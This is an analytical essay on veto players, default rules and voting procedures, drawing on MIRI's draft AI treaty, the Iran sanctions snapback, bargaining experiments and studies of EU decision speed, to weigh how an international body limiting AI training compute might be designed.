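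Additional veto players make this worse, because more of them must agree and each has more reason to hold out. Making change easier in one direction can also discourage it. In the United States Congress, a measure that reduces the deficit needs a simple majority, while one that increases it needs 60 per cent of the votes. Dziuda and Loeper suggest that this can hinder deficit reduction, because legislators know that a cut will be hard to undo. A treaty that let a majority tighten AI limits but required unanimity to loosen them could likewise make the states whose votes it needed reluctant to tighten them.

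The problem disappears in the model if the status quo does not depend on the last agreement. When the same rule returns at the start of every period, today's vote gives nobody an advantage in later bargaining, so players vote for what they currently want. Dziuda and Loeper therefore favour sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date. However, a default that never changes can do worse than a lasting agreement if conditions change rarely and the default suits them badly. The best default in their model varies with circumstances, as when a government ties pensions to inflation.

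### When an extra veto player helps

In *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein (2010) dispute the assumption that more veto players must mean less ability to adapt. Their model has two periods and three players, whose ideal points form an equilateral triangle. In each period, the players who decide policy are chosen at random and must agree with each other. In the first period, they can also lock the policy for the second. Between the periods, an outside shock moves all three ideal points by the same amount.

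If there are two seats, each player holding one has a one-in-three chance of losing it. Suppose the sides of the triangle are 6 points long and losses are again squared distances. A policy halfway between two players is 3 points from each. If they lock it, each expects to lose 9 plus the variance of the shock. If they leave it open, each has a two-in-three chance of losing 9 and a one-in-three chance of being left out and losing 27, an average loss of 15. They will therefore lock the policy if the variance is below 6. With three seats, nobody can be left out, so nobody has a reason to lock it.

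This result depends on Tommasi and colleagues' simplifying assumption that the three players move the policy to the centre of the triangle after every shock. But if the shock is smaller than about 1.7 points, the old policy still lies inside the triangle, and at least one player would veto the move. A third veto player therefore removes the motive for locking a policy, but can still prevent small corrections.

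In a second model, where players meet indefinitely, more veto players make cooperation easier because anyone who breaks an understanding has to share the gains with more partners. Tommasi and colleagues also compare countries and find that those with stable policies are no worse at adapting them. Chile's policies, for example, are both more stable and more adaptable than Argentina's. Countries with more veto players also adapt their policies no less than others, after adjusting for income, region and legal tradition. These comparisons cover national policy in general, so they are only indirect evidence about a treaty.

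For an AI agency, the model supports secure seats more strongly than it supports many seats. The United States and China would never lose their places on MIRI's Council, so they would not need to lock in a rule because they feared exclusion. On a council with rotating members, a state about to leave might insist on a limit that its successors could not change.

### A veto protects the default

The default is the rule that applies if members fail to agree. For a permanent rule, the default is the existing text, but a treaty can specify something else. If it does, each state compares a proposal with that default instead of the existing text.

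Suppose the effect of a limit will drift from 5 to 3 by the next meeting, and the two states prefer 2 and 8. The numbers below measure each rule's effect after the drift.

| Design | Default | What both prefer to it | Who gains from refusing | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent limit | 3 | Nothing | Lenient state | Too loose as algorithms improve |
| Limit that expires | 0 | 0 to 4 | Lenient state | No rule, or a weak renewal |
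| Limit that tightens on schedule | 5 | Nothing | Strict state | Too strict if progress slows |
| Permission for each run | 10 | 6 to 10 | Strict state | Safe projects blocked |

A permanent limit favours the lenient state only while changes in technology make the limit less restrictive in practice. If new safety methods made larger models harmless, the limit would become needlessly strict, and the strict state would gain from refusing to raise it.

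Expiry gives the lenient state a strong position in this example because having no rule is only 2 points from its ideal, so it will renew nothing stricter than 4. If it feared having no rule as much as a rule 6 points from its ideal, it would accept anything up to 8. A default that states fear makes renewal easier to negotiate, but it also does more damage if negotiations fail.

Scheduled tightening would let an agency keep up with technology without a new vote each time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends thresholds that officials can readily update, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says regulators should be able to revise them quickly. A council of veto players cannot guarantee quick revisions, but they could be written into the treaty in advance. The right rate is hard to choose. If the schedule cuts the limit tenfold a year and algorithms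 improve only threefold, the limit will be 37 times too low after three years. If the two rates are reversed, it will be 37 times too high. A schedule can also raise the limit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP that should rise over time so that it catches only a few frontier systems. Under that default, the lenient state would gain from refusing to halt the increases.

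Case-by-case permission suits a state that wants little training anywhere. It also suits a state that wants to hold back a competitor, because that state can refuse the competitor's training run even if it believes the run is safe. The competitor may retaliate when the first state needs permission for its own run, which gives both some reason to judge requests fairly. A state with no plans to train large models has less to fear from retaliation.

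### The defaults in MIRI's draft

The draft's default differs from rule to rule. Its ban on training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP has no end date, and abolishing it would take consensus in the Council. Scher and colleagues want the ban to last until, among other things, researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The United States or China could keep the ban in place by withholding consent, even if the other was satisfied that the conditions for ending it had been met.

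Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a run needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. Either country's inspectors can withhold approval or demand modifications, so here too a veto preserves the restriction. This applies to every party to the treaty, so a French company's run in France would need both approvals, while France would have no say over runs in the United States or China. Developers in this band may also use only techniques on an approved list. Either Council member can veto an addition to that list or an exemption for work such as medical technology.

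Developers need no permission below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. If the rules stay fixed as algorithms improve, developers can do more without permission, and this effect is greatest below that threshold. The technical body's decision to lower the threshold takes effect unless either Council member vetoes it, which would preserve developers' freedom. Some existing technical treaty bodies also let amendments take effect unless members object.

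The emergency rule has a similar effect. If inaction poses a security risk, the head of the technical body can immediately change the training thresholds, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research. The change expires after thirty days unless the Council approves it. A single veto can therefore end an emergency tightening, although it can also preserve the original ban. A discovery that suddenly made small training runs dangerous would test the agreement most severely, but the emergency limits adopted in response would have the least protection against a veto.

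The opposite default would be simple to draft, with the emergency limit staying in place until both Council members voted to remove it. But the head of the technical body could then impose a lasting restriction on two great powers, which would have to agree on who should hold the post. By the logic of Dziuda and Loeper's model, each power would worry less about the current emergency than about being unable to undo the response.

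### The return of sanctions on Iran

The United Nations has used a default to get around vetoes before. In 2015, Iran agreed with six powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme, and Security Council Resolution 2231 provided for lifting UN sanctions in return. The resolution also contained a "snapback". Any participant in the deal that believed Iran was seriously failing to comply could notify the Council, which then had thirty days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, the sanctions would return.

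This made the Russian and Chinese vetoes useless to Iran. A permanent member's veto can block a resolution, but the sanctions would return unless the Security Council passed one to keep them lifted. Britain, France or the United States could each have vetoed that resolution.

Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the mechanism was due to expire. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won four of the Council's fifteen votes. It needed nine, so nobody had to veto it. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a delay of about six months also won four votes, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

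Iran, Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the three European governments had not properly used the deal's dispute procedure and had broken their own commitments under the deal. The Europeans replied that they had started that procedure in 2020 and that Iran had exceeded the nuclear limits for years. On 18 October, the resolution's original end date, Iran, Russia and China declared that it and all its restrictions had expired. A similar dispute arose in 2020, when the United States tried to trigger the snapback two years after leaving the deal. Most Council members held that it was no longer a participant, and the Council took no action.

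The snapback therefore overcame the veto inside the Council but did not make Russia and China accept or enforce the sanctions. An AI agency would face the same problem if a default took effect against the wishes of the United States or China. The agency would at least need to settle in advance who could trigger the default and who would decide whether the trigger was valid.

A snapback could still help with the deadlock that Dziuda and Loeper describe. The Council might raise a training limit for a trial year and let either member restore the old limit by giving notice. The strict state could then agree to the trial without fearing that the lenient state would block a return. But restoring the limit would not remove any dangerous model that developers had trained during the trial.

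### Entrenching restrictions or letting them lapse

This irreversibility is the best reason to entrench restrictions. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, classifies the ways governments could lose their ability to restrain AI according to how hard each would be to reverse. He considers algorithmic progress and the development of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to undo. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Even if its developer deleted it, they could not prove to other states that no copy survived, since the weights of the largest open models fit into about one terabyte. A needlessly strict limit does harm only until governments raise it, so governments that don't know whether a limit is too strict or too loose should err on the side of strictness.

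An expiry date could also be dangerous before it arrived. States that expected the limit to lapse would have reason to prepare large training runs in advance, and each would fear that the others were further ahead. A permanent limit would give them less reason to prepare.

The argument for letting restrictions lapse also rests on reversibility. A strict limit is easy to correct only if governments can raise it, and a single government can block changes to an entrenched limit. Suppose a needless ban does 1 unit of harm a year and a catastrophe would do 1,000. If governments could repeal the ban after three years, it would be worth having when the chance of a catastrophe without it was above about 0.3 per cent. If a veto kept it in force for fifty years, the chance would have to be above about 5 per cent. Scher and colleagues, who consider even a 10 per cent risk of extinction unacceptable,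 would keep the ban in both cases. Someone who put the risk at 1 per cent would support the ban only if it could be repealed early.

A state may also block repeal for reasons unrelated to safety. A country that is behind in AI can benefit from a ban that holds back the leader, and it can always say that the evidence for repeal is not yet good enough. Under MIRI's draft, the leader can then only withdraw on 12 months' notice, during which the others may act to ensure it does not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. A dispute over a modest increase in the limit could therefore put the whole agreement at risk. Restrictions that expire are also easier to adopt, because a state that might refuse to tighten the rules permanently after an accident could accept a temporary change.

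The case for entrenchment is stronger for the basic ban, where one mistake could be permanent, than for approvals of narrow medical or scientific projects. A refusal to approve such a project could lapse after a fixed period unless both inspectors renewed it. An emergency tightening falls between the two. It could last a year instead of thirty days, long enough to investigate the danger, and then revert to the earlier limit unless the Council agreed on something else. The treaty would have to define the earlier limit by its effect rather than in FLOP. At Ho's best guess of tenfold progress a year, the old FLOP limit would be ten times weaker when it returned than when the emergency rule replaced it.

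## Laboratory experiments on vetoes and unanimity

When a negotiation between governments fails, outsiders can rarely tell whether no acceptable rule existed or the parties missed one, because they do not know what each government would have accepted. Laboratory experimenters do know, because they set the payoffs. Most of these experiments use a game that David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989. A computer picks one member of a group at random to propose how to divide a sum of money, and everyone votes. If the proposal fails, the sum shrinks and the computer picks a proposer again.

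### Delay

In the standard solution of this game, the first proposal always passes. If there are *n* players and a fraction *δ* of the money remains after a failed vote, each player can expect *δ*/*n* of the current sum by waiting. The proposer offers that much to as many other members as the rule requires and keeps the rest. With three players and a *δ* of 0.9, each offer is 30 per cent of the money. The proposer needs one other vote under majority rule and keeps 70 per cent, but needs both under unanimity and keeps 40 per cent.

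Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, compared majority rule with unanimity in an experiment on 48 Oxford students in groups of three. Each group had £20 to divide, and the amount left shrank by 10 per cent after each failed vote. Half the students played under majority rule and half under unanimity, and each student played 15 times with changing partners. At the first vote, 87 per cent of proposals passed under majority rule and 70 per cent under unanimity.

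Part of this gap arises because three people must agree instead of two, but the students also voted differently. They refused offers at the predicted level 48 per cent of the time under majority rule and 64 per cent under unanimity. Miller and Vanberg suggest that refusing is riskier under majority rule because the next proposer may leave the refuser out. In the 22 cases where a refusal under unanimity counted, the refuser gained little. The average offer rose from 28 to 32 per cent, but the sum had shrunk from £20 to £18, so the refuser's offer rose by about 16 pence while the group lost £2.

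A second experiment only partly confirmed this. In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2014) had 101 students divide £20 in groups of three or £50 in groups of seven, and halved the sum after each failed proposal. Proposals failed more often in the larger groups under both majority rule and unanimity. But unanimity lowered the passage rate by 14 percentage points in small groups and by only 8 in large ones, whereas Buchanan and Tullock had expected it to hinder agreement more as groups grew. Members of large groups accepted 75 per cent of offers below an equal share under unanimity, compared with 51 per cent under majority rule. The effect of unanimity on passage is uncertain, since only two sessions tested each combination of size and rule. Once Miller and Vanberg allowed for similarities within sessions, the effect was significant only at the 10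 per cent level.

The second experiment also helps check the earlier calculation that 29 states with independent opinions would almost never all agree. In groups of seven under unanimity, members other than the proposer voted yes 91 per cent of the time. If those six votes had been independent, all six would have been yes 57 per cent of the time, but 67 per cent of proposals passed. The votes were correlated, probably because everyone could see which proposals were fair.

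In *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity*, Agranov and Tergiman (2018) had 155 students in Los Angeles, in groups of five, divide 250 tokens, worth $5, by unanimous vote. Each failed vote reduced the remaining tokens by 20 per cent. Without communication, 44 per cent of groups had delays, and groups lost about 15 per cent of the money. When members could send messages before the proposal, fewer than 7 per cent of groups had delays, and groups kept 99 per cent of the money.

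| Experiment | Group size | Loss after a failed vote | Passed at first vote, majority | Passed at first vote, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and Vanberg, first | 3 | 10% | 87% | 70% |
| Miller and Vanberg, second | 3 | 50% | 88% | 74% |
| Miller and Vanberg, second | 7 | 50% | 75% | 67% |
| Agranov and Tergiman, no messages | 5 | 20% | not tested | 56% |
| Agranov and Tergiman, messages | 5 | 20% | not tested | over 93% |

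*Miller and Vanberg's figures cover every proposal that members submitted, and Agranov and Tergiman's cover only the one that each group voted on.*

These students could talk without penalty, but in *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, every second of talk raised the chance that the game would end before anyone could make a proposal. Talks lasted longer under unanimity than under majority rule. An AI agency would resemble the second experiment if its limit on AI training weakened while the members negotiated.

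The spatial model does not explain these failures. Any split that gave everyone something was better for all of them than never agreeing, so the winset was large even under unanimity. The players failed because they disagreed over which split to choose. Chen and Ordeshook's model includes this motive for holding out, but in its equilibrium the first proposer offers enough to prevent a refusal, which the students often did not do.

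People seem to consider the costs of a voting rule when they choose one. In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) let groups choose their own rule. The groups tended to require fewer votes when reaching a decision was costly and losing a vote did little harm, as Buchanan and Tullock predicted.

### Who gains from a veto

Unanimity made the division of money more equal. In Miller and Vanberg's first experiment, more than three-quarters of the later proposals under majority rule gave one member nothing, while almost every proposal under unanimity gave each member at least 30 per cent. When Agranov and Tergiman allowed messages under unanimity, over 90 per cent of agreements split the tokens exactly equally among the five members, although the standard solution gives the proposer 90 tokens and everyone else 40. Members used public messages to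 argue for equality and private ones to lobby for themselves. *Communication in multilateral bargaining*, Agranov and Tergiman's earlier paper, reports that under majority rule proposers took a significantly higher share when members could communicate, partly because the others competed for a place in the winning coalition.

If only one member has a veto, the others compete to be the partner it needs. Suppose three players have equal chances of proposing, and a proposal needs the veto holder and one other vote. The veto holder's expected share then works out at

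(2 − *δ*)/(6 − 5*δ*)

which is 43 per cent if a failed vote halves the money and 84 per cent if it costs only 5 per cent. The veto holder gains from patience because it cannot be left out of a later deal. As delay becomes costless, its share approaches everything, in line with Winter (1994), in *Voting And Vetoing*, who finds that players without a veto earn nothing in equilibrium.

*Veto power in committees* (Kagel, Sung and Winter, 2010) tested both rates of shrinkage in groups of three. Committees with a veto holder took longer to decide than those without one, and players without a veto were much more willing to compromise than the veto holder. Having a veto also made a proposer considerably more powerful. Sung's *Dissertation abstract* (2007) therefore suggests limiting a veto holder's right to propose or to chair the committee.

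In these games the committee dissolves once it agrees, whereas an agency's rules stay in force until members change them. Nunnari (2021) included this persistence in an experiment with 96 students in San Diego, who formed committees of three with one veto holder each. In every round a committee divided 60 tokens, worth $2, and the previous division stood unless the veto holder and at least one other member voted to change it. After each round, a die roll determined whether the game continued, with a probability of one half in some sessions and three-quarters in others.

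The veto holder's share gradually rose. Its successful proposals typically took money from the richer of the other two players and split it with the poorer. In the sessions with longer games, these proposals took an average of 17 tokens from the richer player, giving 9 to the poorer and 8 to the veto holder. Once the veto holder had at least two-thirds of the money, it still had that much after the next round 97 or 98 per cent of the time. This fits the spatial model, in which the only division nobody can overturn gives the veto holder all the money. Under any other division, it can always find a partner to share a gain with at the third player's expense.

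Equal or nearly equal divisions survived a round 80 per cent of the time in the longer games and 55 per cent in the shorter ones, although Nunnari's equilibrium predicts that committees will abandon them at once. This result is compatible with Tsebelis's theory, because a large winset permits change without requiring it. *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining* offers a possible explanation: patient players without a veto can protect each other if both start with a high share.

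A permanent veto for one or two powers would thus be most dangerous to the members that lack one. Nunnari (2018), in *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power*, recalls that smaller countries feared this at the 1945 San Francisco conference that founded the United Nations. In theory, the veto holder cannot increase its share if only the other members can make proposals. Under unanimity, no member could take money from another, but a division that used up the budget could never change.

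A limited veto might satisfy some holders. In the bargaining experiment in *Why do People Veto?* (2000), people who could veto an offer cared about having that power but not about how strong it was. But they were bargaining over small sums, and a government would probably look closely at what its veto could stop.

### Judging uncertain risks

A voting rule also affects how well members use what they know. Suppose five states vote on revising an AI rule, and all want the revision only if it is sound. Half of all revisions are sound. Each state runs its own test, which is right 80 per cent of the time, but cannot share its evidence with the others.

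If every state votes according to its test, all five support a sound revision only 33 per cent of the time. A state with a negative test might do better to vote yes. Under unanimity its vote matters only if the other four vote yes, and four positive tests and one negative would make the odds 64 to 1 that the revision is sound. But if every state reasons this way, a yes vote is no longer good evidence of a positive test. In equilibrium, a state with a negative test votes yes about 56 per cent of the time.

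| Rule and behaviour | Sound revisions adopted | Harmful revisions adopted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, states follow their tests | 33% | 0.03% | 66% |
| Unanimity, strategic voting | 63% | 11% | 76% |
| Majority, states follow their tests | 94% | 6% | 94% |

Simple majority rule makes the best use of the test results, but it does not protect a state from a revision that would, for example, expose its military secrets. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2015), in *Get Rid of Unanimity*, propose majority rule with a veto. Members can vote yes, no or veto, and a proposal passes if it has a majority and nobody vetoes it. A state can then vote no because its test was negative and save the veto for a change that would harm it. In the example, all five members want the same thing, so nobody needs the veto and the results are the same as under majority rule. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer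 and Malherbe (2018), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, prove that such rules are Pareto superior to the usual unanimity rules, meaning that some members do better and none does worse.

In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) found that majority rule with a veto outperformed unanimity, and that their model of strategic voting predicted behaviour fairly well. In a 2015 article for the World Economic Forum, they recommended unanimity with constructive abstention, which lets a member withhold support without blocking the decision.

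This matters for AI because governments would often vote based on secret intelligence or unpublished tests of their own companies' models. Under consensus, a state with mild doubts can either object and stop the decision or stay silent, in which case its doubts have no effect. If states could vote no without vetoing, the agency could count their doubts without letting each one block a decision. This would not help MIRI's two-member Council, where a majority requires both members.

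The table treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, which is often wrong for AI. Suppose the states are voting on a risky training run, and approving a dangerous run would be 100 times as bad as refusing a safe one. Odds of 64 to 1 that the run is safe are then too low, so the states should approve it only if all five tests are favourable. Unanimity is the right rule for that vote, and each state can vote as its test indicates. If the states are instead voting on whether to tighten a limit that may be too loose, the same weighting of errors makes one alarming test out of five reason enough to act. Under unanimity, however, states that followed their tests would not act unless all five were alarming.

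Delay can improve a decision too. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* cites a theoretical result that majority rule tends to produce agreement too early when waiting would increase the gains. Suppose three players can divide £24 now or £30 in a final round. The final proposer could take almost everything, and each player has an equal chance of being that proposer, so each expects about £10 from waiting. Under majority rule, today's proposer can pay one partner £10 and keep £14, although the group would gain £6 by waiting. Under unanimity, the proposer would have to pay both partners £10 and keep only £4, so the proposer prefers to wait. An agency might benefit from waiting for a better safety study.

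Sometimes the only way to learn whether a new rule works is to try it. In *Policy Experimentation in Committees*, Anesi and Bowen model a committee whose members repeatedly choose between a risky reform and a safe alternative. If some members have vetoes, the committee experiments as much as it should only when it can redistribute enough of the gains. Without vetoes, a small amount of redistribution is enough.

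### From students to states

Nearly all the bargaining experiments divide money, so each player's ideal is to take everything. The players' ideal points are therefore as far apart as the game allows, and a new player's ideal point cannot lie between them. These experiments can test the effect of the number of veto players, but not the effect of the distance between them or absorption. Two governments that both feared an AI catastrophe might agree more easily than students dividing £20. But money is easy to split and can compensate a loser, which may make agreement easier in the experiments. Experimenters have seen more delay when a committee bargains over a policy alone than when its members can also divide private gains.

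A fair division is also easier to identify in the laboratory. Agranov and Tergiman's groups could agree on a fifth for each member, but the United States and China have no equally obvious way to share the burden of a training limit. Much higher stakes could make the two countries more careful to avoid failure, or less willing to accept a small loss for the sake of fairness.

States also deal with each other for decades, while most of these students changed partners after every game. A government may refuse a good offer to build a reputation for toughness, or accept a poor one because it expects a favour later. Unlike the students, whose acceptance was final, a government also has to defend the result at home. Its parliament can reject an agreement it has signed, and messages that reassure foreign negotiators may anger voters.

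The largest difference between these experiments and an agency may be what happens after a failed vote. In the usual experiment, the money shrinks for everyone, so everyone has a reason to settle. Players in *Legislative bargaining with costly communication* received fixed payments if the talks broke down. In some sessions these payments were unequal, which is closer to the position of states that would lose different amounts by leaving an agency. But the players as a group still lost by failing to agree. Policy drift gives the lenient state a motive to refuse that the students did not have.

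## Decision speed in the European Union as it grew

The European Union provides evidence from governments instead of students. It grew from 6 members to 9 in 1973, 10 in 1981, 12 in 1986, 15 in 1995, 25 in 2004 and 28 by 2013, and fell to 27 when Britain left in 2020. Treaties replaced unanimity with qualified majority voting in whole policy areas on known dates, especially in 1987 and 1993. Official databases record when the Commission made each of thousands of proposals and when the Council of Ministers adopted it. Researchers can therefore compare how quickly the same institution made decisions with different numbers of members and under different voting rules.

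### What enlargement should do

Enlargement adds a veto player only where the Council needs unanimity. Suppose seven governments with one vote each hold positions 1 to 7 on a scale of European integration, and an eighth joins. Until the 1990s, a qualified majority meant about five-sevenths of the votes, which in this example is five of seven governments or six of eight.

| Members | Core under unanimity | Core under qualified majority |
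|---|---|---|
| Seven, at 1 to 7 | 1 to 7 | 3 to 5 |
| An eighth joins at 4 | 1 to 7 | 3 to 5 |
| An eighth joins at 10 | 1 to 10 | 3 to 6 |

A new member with a position in the middle leaves the core unchanged under either rule. A new member at position 10 extends the core by three points under unanimity but by only one under qualified majority, because the others can outvote it. Enlargement should therefore hamper unanimous decisions more than majority ones, and only if the new members hold unusual positions.

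The spatial model shows which rules can change, but not how soon. To predict speed, Schulz and König (2000), in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, assume that when a proposal lacks support, governments that want it try to win over the reluctant ones with payments or concessions, which takes time. A longer core, which they call the gridlock interval, should therefore mean slower decisions.

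### Measuring a wait that has not ended

Many proposals are still pending when a study's data collection ends. *In the Shadow of the Vote?* (Golub 1999) covers 1,262 directives that the Commission proposed between 1974 and 1995. Directives are laws that set a goal and leave each member state to choose the means. By the end of 1996, the Council had adopted 1,006 of these proposals, the Commission had withdrawn 121, and 135 were pending.

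Suppose two proposals took 100 and 200 days, and a third is still pending after 900. Leaving out the third gives an average of 150 days. Treating it as finished gives 400, but the true average must be higher. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, records the third proposal as lasting at least 900 days. It estimates the hazard rate, the chance that the Council will adopt a proposal in the next short interval if it has not yet done so.

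Golub and Schulz and König both use a log-logistic model, in which this chance can rise at first and then fall as difficult proposals get stuck. The share of proposals still pending after *t* days is

*S*(*t*) = 1 / [1 + (*at*)<sup>*b*</sup>]

where *b* sets the shape of the curve and half the proposals pass by day 1/*a*. A different voting rule changes *a*, which multiplies every waiting time by the same number. Schulz and König estimate a coefficient of 1.574 for the voting rule, and *e*<sup>1.574</sup> is 4.8. Unanimous decisions thus take 4.8 times as long as majority decisions that are otherwise alike.

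### The voting rule

That estimate comes from 5,183 proposals for binding laws of all kinds, made between 1984 and 1994. Golub's model covers the 1,141 directives that the Council had adopted or still had before it. He finds that between 1974 and 1979, proposals subject to a qualified majority took 74 per cent less time than those that required unanimity.

Golub's result surprised scholars because most believed that majority voting hardly functioned in the 1970s. Under the Luxembourg Compromise of 1966, governments agreed to seek solutions acceptable to all when very important national interests were at stake, and France insisted that talks then continue until everyone agreed. Kleine (*All Roads Lead Away from Rome?*, 2008) observes that member states still almost never vote. But a voting rule can affect decisions even when no vote is held, because a government that expects to lose has a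 reason to settle.

Golub and Ovádek (2024), in *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making*, studied the Paris summit of December 1974, where leaders renounced the practice of making every decision depend on unanimous consent. Golub and Ovádek found that the announcement had no significant effect on later decisions. They argue that this is mainly because the formal voting rules had been working as written all along. They compare the possibility of a vote to a nuclear deterrent, which can work without being used.

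The size of the advantage is less certain. Golub estimates that majority voting cut decision time by only 13 per cent after 1979, while Schulz and König, who study only years after 1979, find a much larger effect. Their samples differ greatly. More than two-thirds of the proposals in Schulz and König's sample concerned agriculture or trade, where the Council takes many routine decisions.

In Schulz and König's data, majority rule greatly raises the chance of adoption during the first 300 days, but after that the two rules perform about equally. Proposals still pending by then are presumably the contentious ones, and governments may prefer to keep talking rather than outvote a determined opponent. If so, the average ratio of 4.8 overstates how much majority voting would speed up the hardest decisions.

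### The number of members

Studies of enlargement disagree even about its direction. Golub's 1999 study finds that the arrival of Greece, Spain and Portugal slowed neither unanimous nor majority decisions. Golub (2007), in *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making*, finds that enlargement made decisions on the most important types of law faster. Hertz and Leuffen (2011), in *Too big to run?*, find the opposite in all the directives, regulations and decisions that the Commission proposed between 1976 and 2006. (Regulations apply directly in every member state, and decisions bind only those they address.)

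Studies disagree partly because conditions change while a proposal waits. If a proposal was made in 1985 and adopted in 1990, the Union grew from ten members to twelve in that time, and a treaty may have changed the proposal's voting rule. A study that records only the conditions on the first day attributes the whole wait to those conditions. Golub's 1999 study split the data at the treaty changes and treated proposals still pending on those dates as unfinished.

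Hertz and Leuffen instead used a Cox model that updates the conditions while a proposal awaits adoption. In its basic form, this model assumes that each factor changes the chance of adoption by the same proportion throughout. Schulz and König had rejected it because the effect of the voting rule faded over time. The choice of model matters because it can alter the findings. König (2008), in *Analysing the Process of EU Legislative Decision-Making*, reports that three effects changed direction when Golub reanalysed an enlarged version of his data with a Cox model.

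Researchers also disagree about which laws to count. Golub leaves out regulations because many of them merely update farm prices, customs duties or quotas. However, directives make up less than a fifth of the Union's legislation, and König denies that they are more controversial. He measures controversy by the share of proposals that ministers had to discuss instead of approving in a batch. Ministers discussed 27 per cent of proposed directives and 16 per cent of proposed regulations between 1987 and 1993, but 10 and 17 per cent between 1995 and 1999. An AI agency's revision of a training limit would resemble a regulation in form, because it would change a number in an existing rule, but it might be as controversial as a major new directive.

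The EU's largest enlargement added ten states in 2004. Toshkov (2017), in *The Impact of the Eastern Enlargement on the Decision-Making Capacity*, examined proposals from 1994 to 2012 under the procedure in which the Council and the European Parliament legislate jointly. The share of proposed directives that passed within two years rose from just under 50 per cent before the enlargement to more than 60 per cent after it. For all types of law combined, speed hardly changed.

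This was a simple before-and-after comparison, and Toshkov warns that nobody can separate the effects of enlargement from those of the other reforms of those years. The Council normally decides by qualified majority under the joint procedure, so his figures show that 25 governments can decide as fast as 15 when none of them has a veto, but not how fast they would decide if each had one.

Golub suggests that enlargement did so little harm because candidates must accept the existing laws and every current member must agree to admit them, which tends to keep out states with extreme positions. Toshkov compared the positions of the 12 states that joined in 2004 and 2007 on 115 disputed issues. They held similar positions on 79, and on 28 issues they were together near the status quo. The outcome still moved away from the status quo on 15 of those 28, so even when the newcomers disagreed with the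 rest as a group, they often could not protect a rule they liked.

### The distance between governments

Golub's 1999 study had no measure of preferences, so it used Margaret Thatcher's election in 1979 as a sign of greater disagreement. Waiting times then rose by 38 per cent under unanimity and by 362 per cent under majority voting. This fits veto player theory badly, because a single opponent should cause more delay under unanimity, where it has a veto. Golub's marker applies to every proposal from 1979 onwards, although Thatcher left office in 1990, so it may reflect other changes after 1979.

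König (2007), in *Divergence or convergence?*, estimated each government's position in each policy area from its parties' election manifestos. He then matched the gap between the two most extreme governments to 9,131 proposals from 1984 to 1999. Decisions on agriculture, trade and the internal market took longer when the gap was wider. His coefficients imply that each extra point in the gap added roughly 7 per cent to the waiting time in agriculture and 12 per cent in trade and the internal market, while majority voting cut the waiting time by about half. He found no sign that governments' positions converged over time, although some scholars had expected regular contact to bring them closer.

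The measure is crude. It bases a government's position on the internal market partly on how often its parties' manifestos praised free enterprise or decentralisation, which may reveal little about the government's view of a particular law. In addition, the gap between the two most extreme positions equals the length of the core only when a decision requires unanimity. About two-thirds of the proposals needed just a qualified majority, which could outvote the governments at the extremes.

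*Legislative Activity and Gridlock in the European Union* (Crombez and Hix, 2014) tests the core more directly. Its model combines preferences and voting procedures into one quantity, the length of the gridlock interval, and predicts that they have an effect only through it. The Union should pass more laws when the interval is short. The paper's analysis of legislation between 1979 and 2009 supports this. It is better evidence for Tsebelis's theory than the studies of speed because it does not assume that a longer core causes longer waits.

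### The Parliament's share of the delay

The European Parliament became an additional veto player in more and more policy areas. Schulz and König estimate that giving it a formal role made decisions take almost four times as long. Golub finds that decision time increased by 147 per cent under the cooperation procedure and 174 per cent under the later joint procedure, while König's coefficients imply an increase of only about 16 per cent.

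| Study | Laws and period | Unanimity compared with majority | More members | Role for Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golub, 1999 | 1,141 directives, 1974–95 | 3.9 times as long before 1979, about 1.15 times after | No effect | 147–174% longer |
| Schulz and König | 5,183 proposals of all kinds, 1984–94 | 4.8 times as long | Not tested | 286% longer |
| Golub, 2007 | 1,669 directives, from 1968 | Slower | Faster | Slower |
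| König, 2007 | 9,131 proposals of all kinds, 1984–99 | About twice as long | Not tested | About 16% longer |
| Hertz and Leuffen | All kinds, 1976–2006 | Not compared here | Slower | Not compared here |
| Toshkov | Joint procedure, 1994–2012 | Not tested | No slowdown | Not tested |

Schulz and König expected a delay because the Parliament wanted more integration than any government did. Its ideal point lay outside the Council's core, so its veto was not absorbed. But the Parliament's new role also brought second and third readings and a conciliation committee, which take time even when everyone agrees. Toshkov attributes part of the faster passage of directives after 2004 to early agreements, in which the Council and the Parliament settle a law without all these stages. That suggests the extra stages caused much of the earlier delay. An AI agency could avoid some of this delay by including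 a new veto holder in the drafting instead of asking for its consent at the end.

### Proposals that nobody made

Häge and Toshkov (2011), in *Anticipating Resistance*, argue that the Council adopts nearly all of the Commission's proposals partly because the Commission does not propose what governments would reject. Proposals that were never made do not appear in any database of waiting times.

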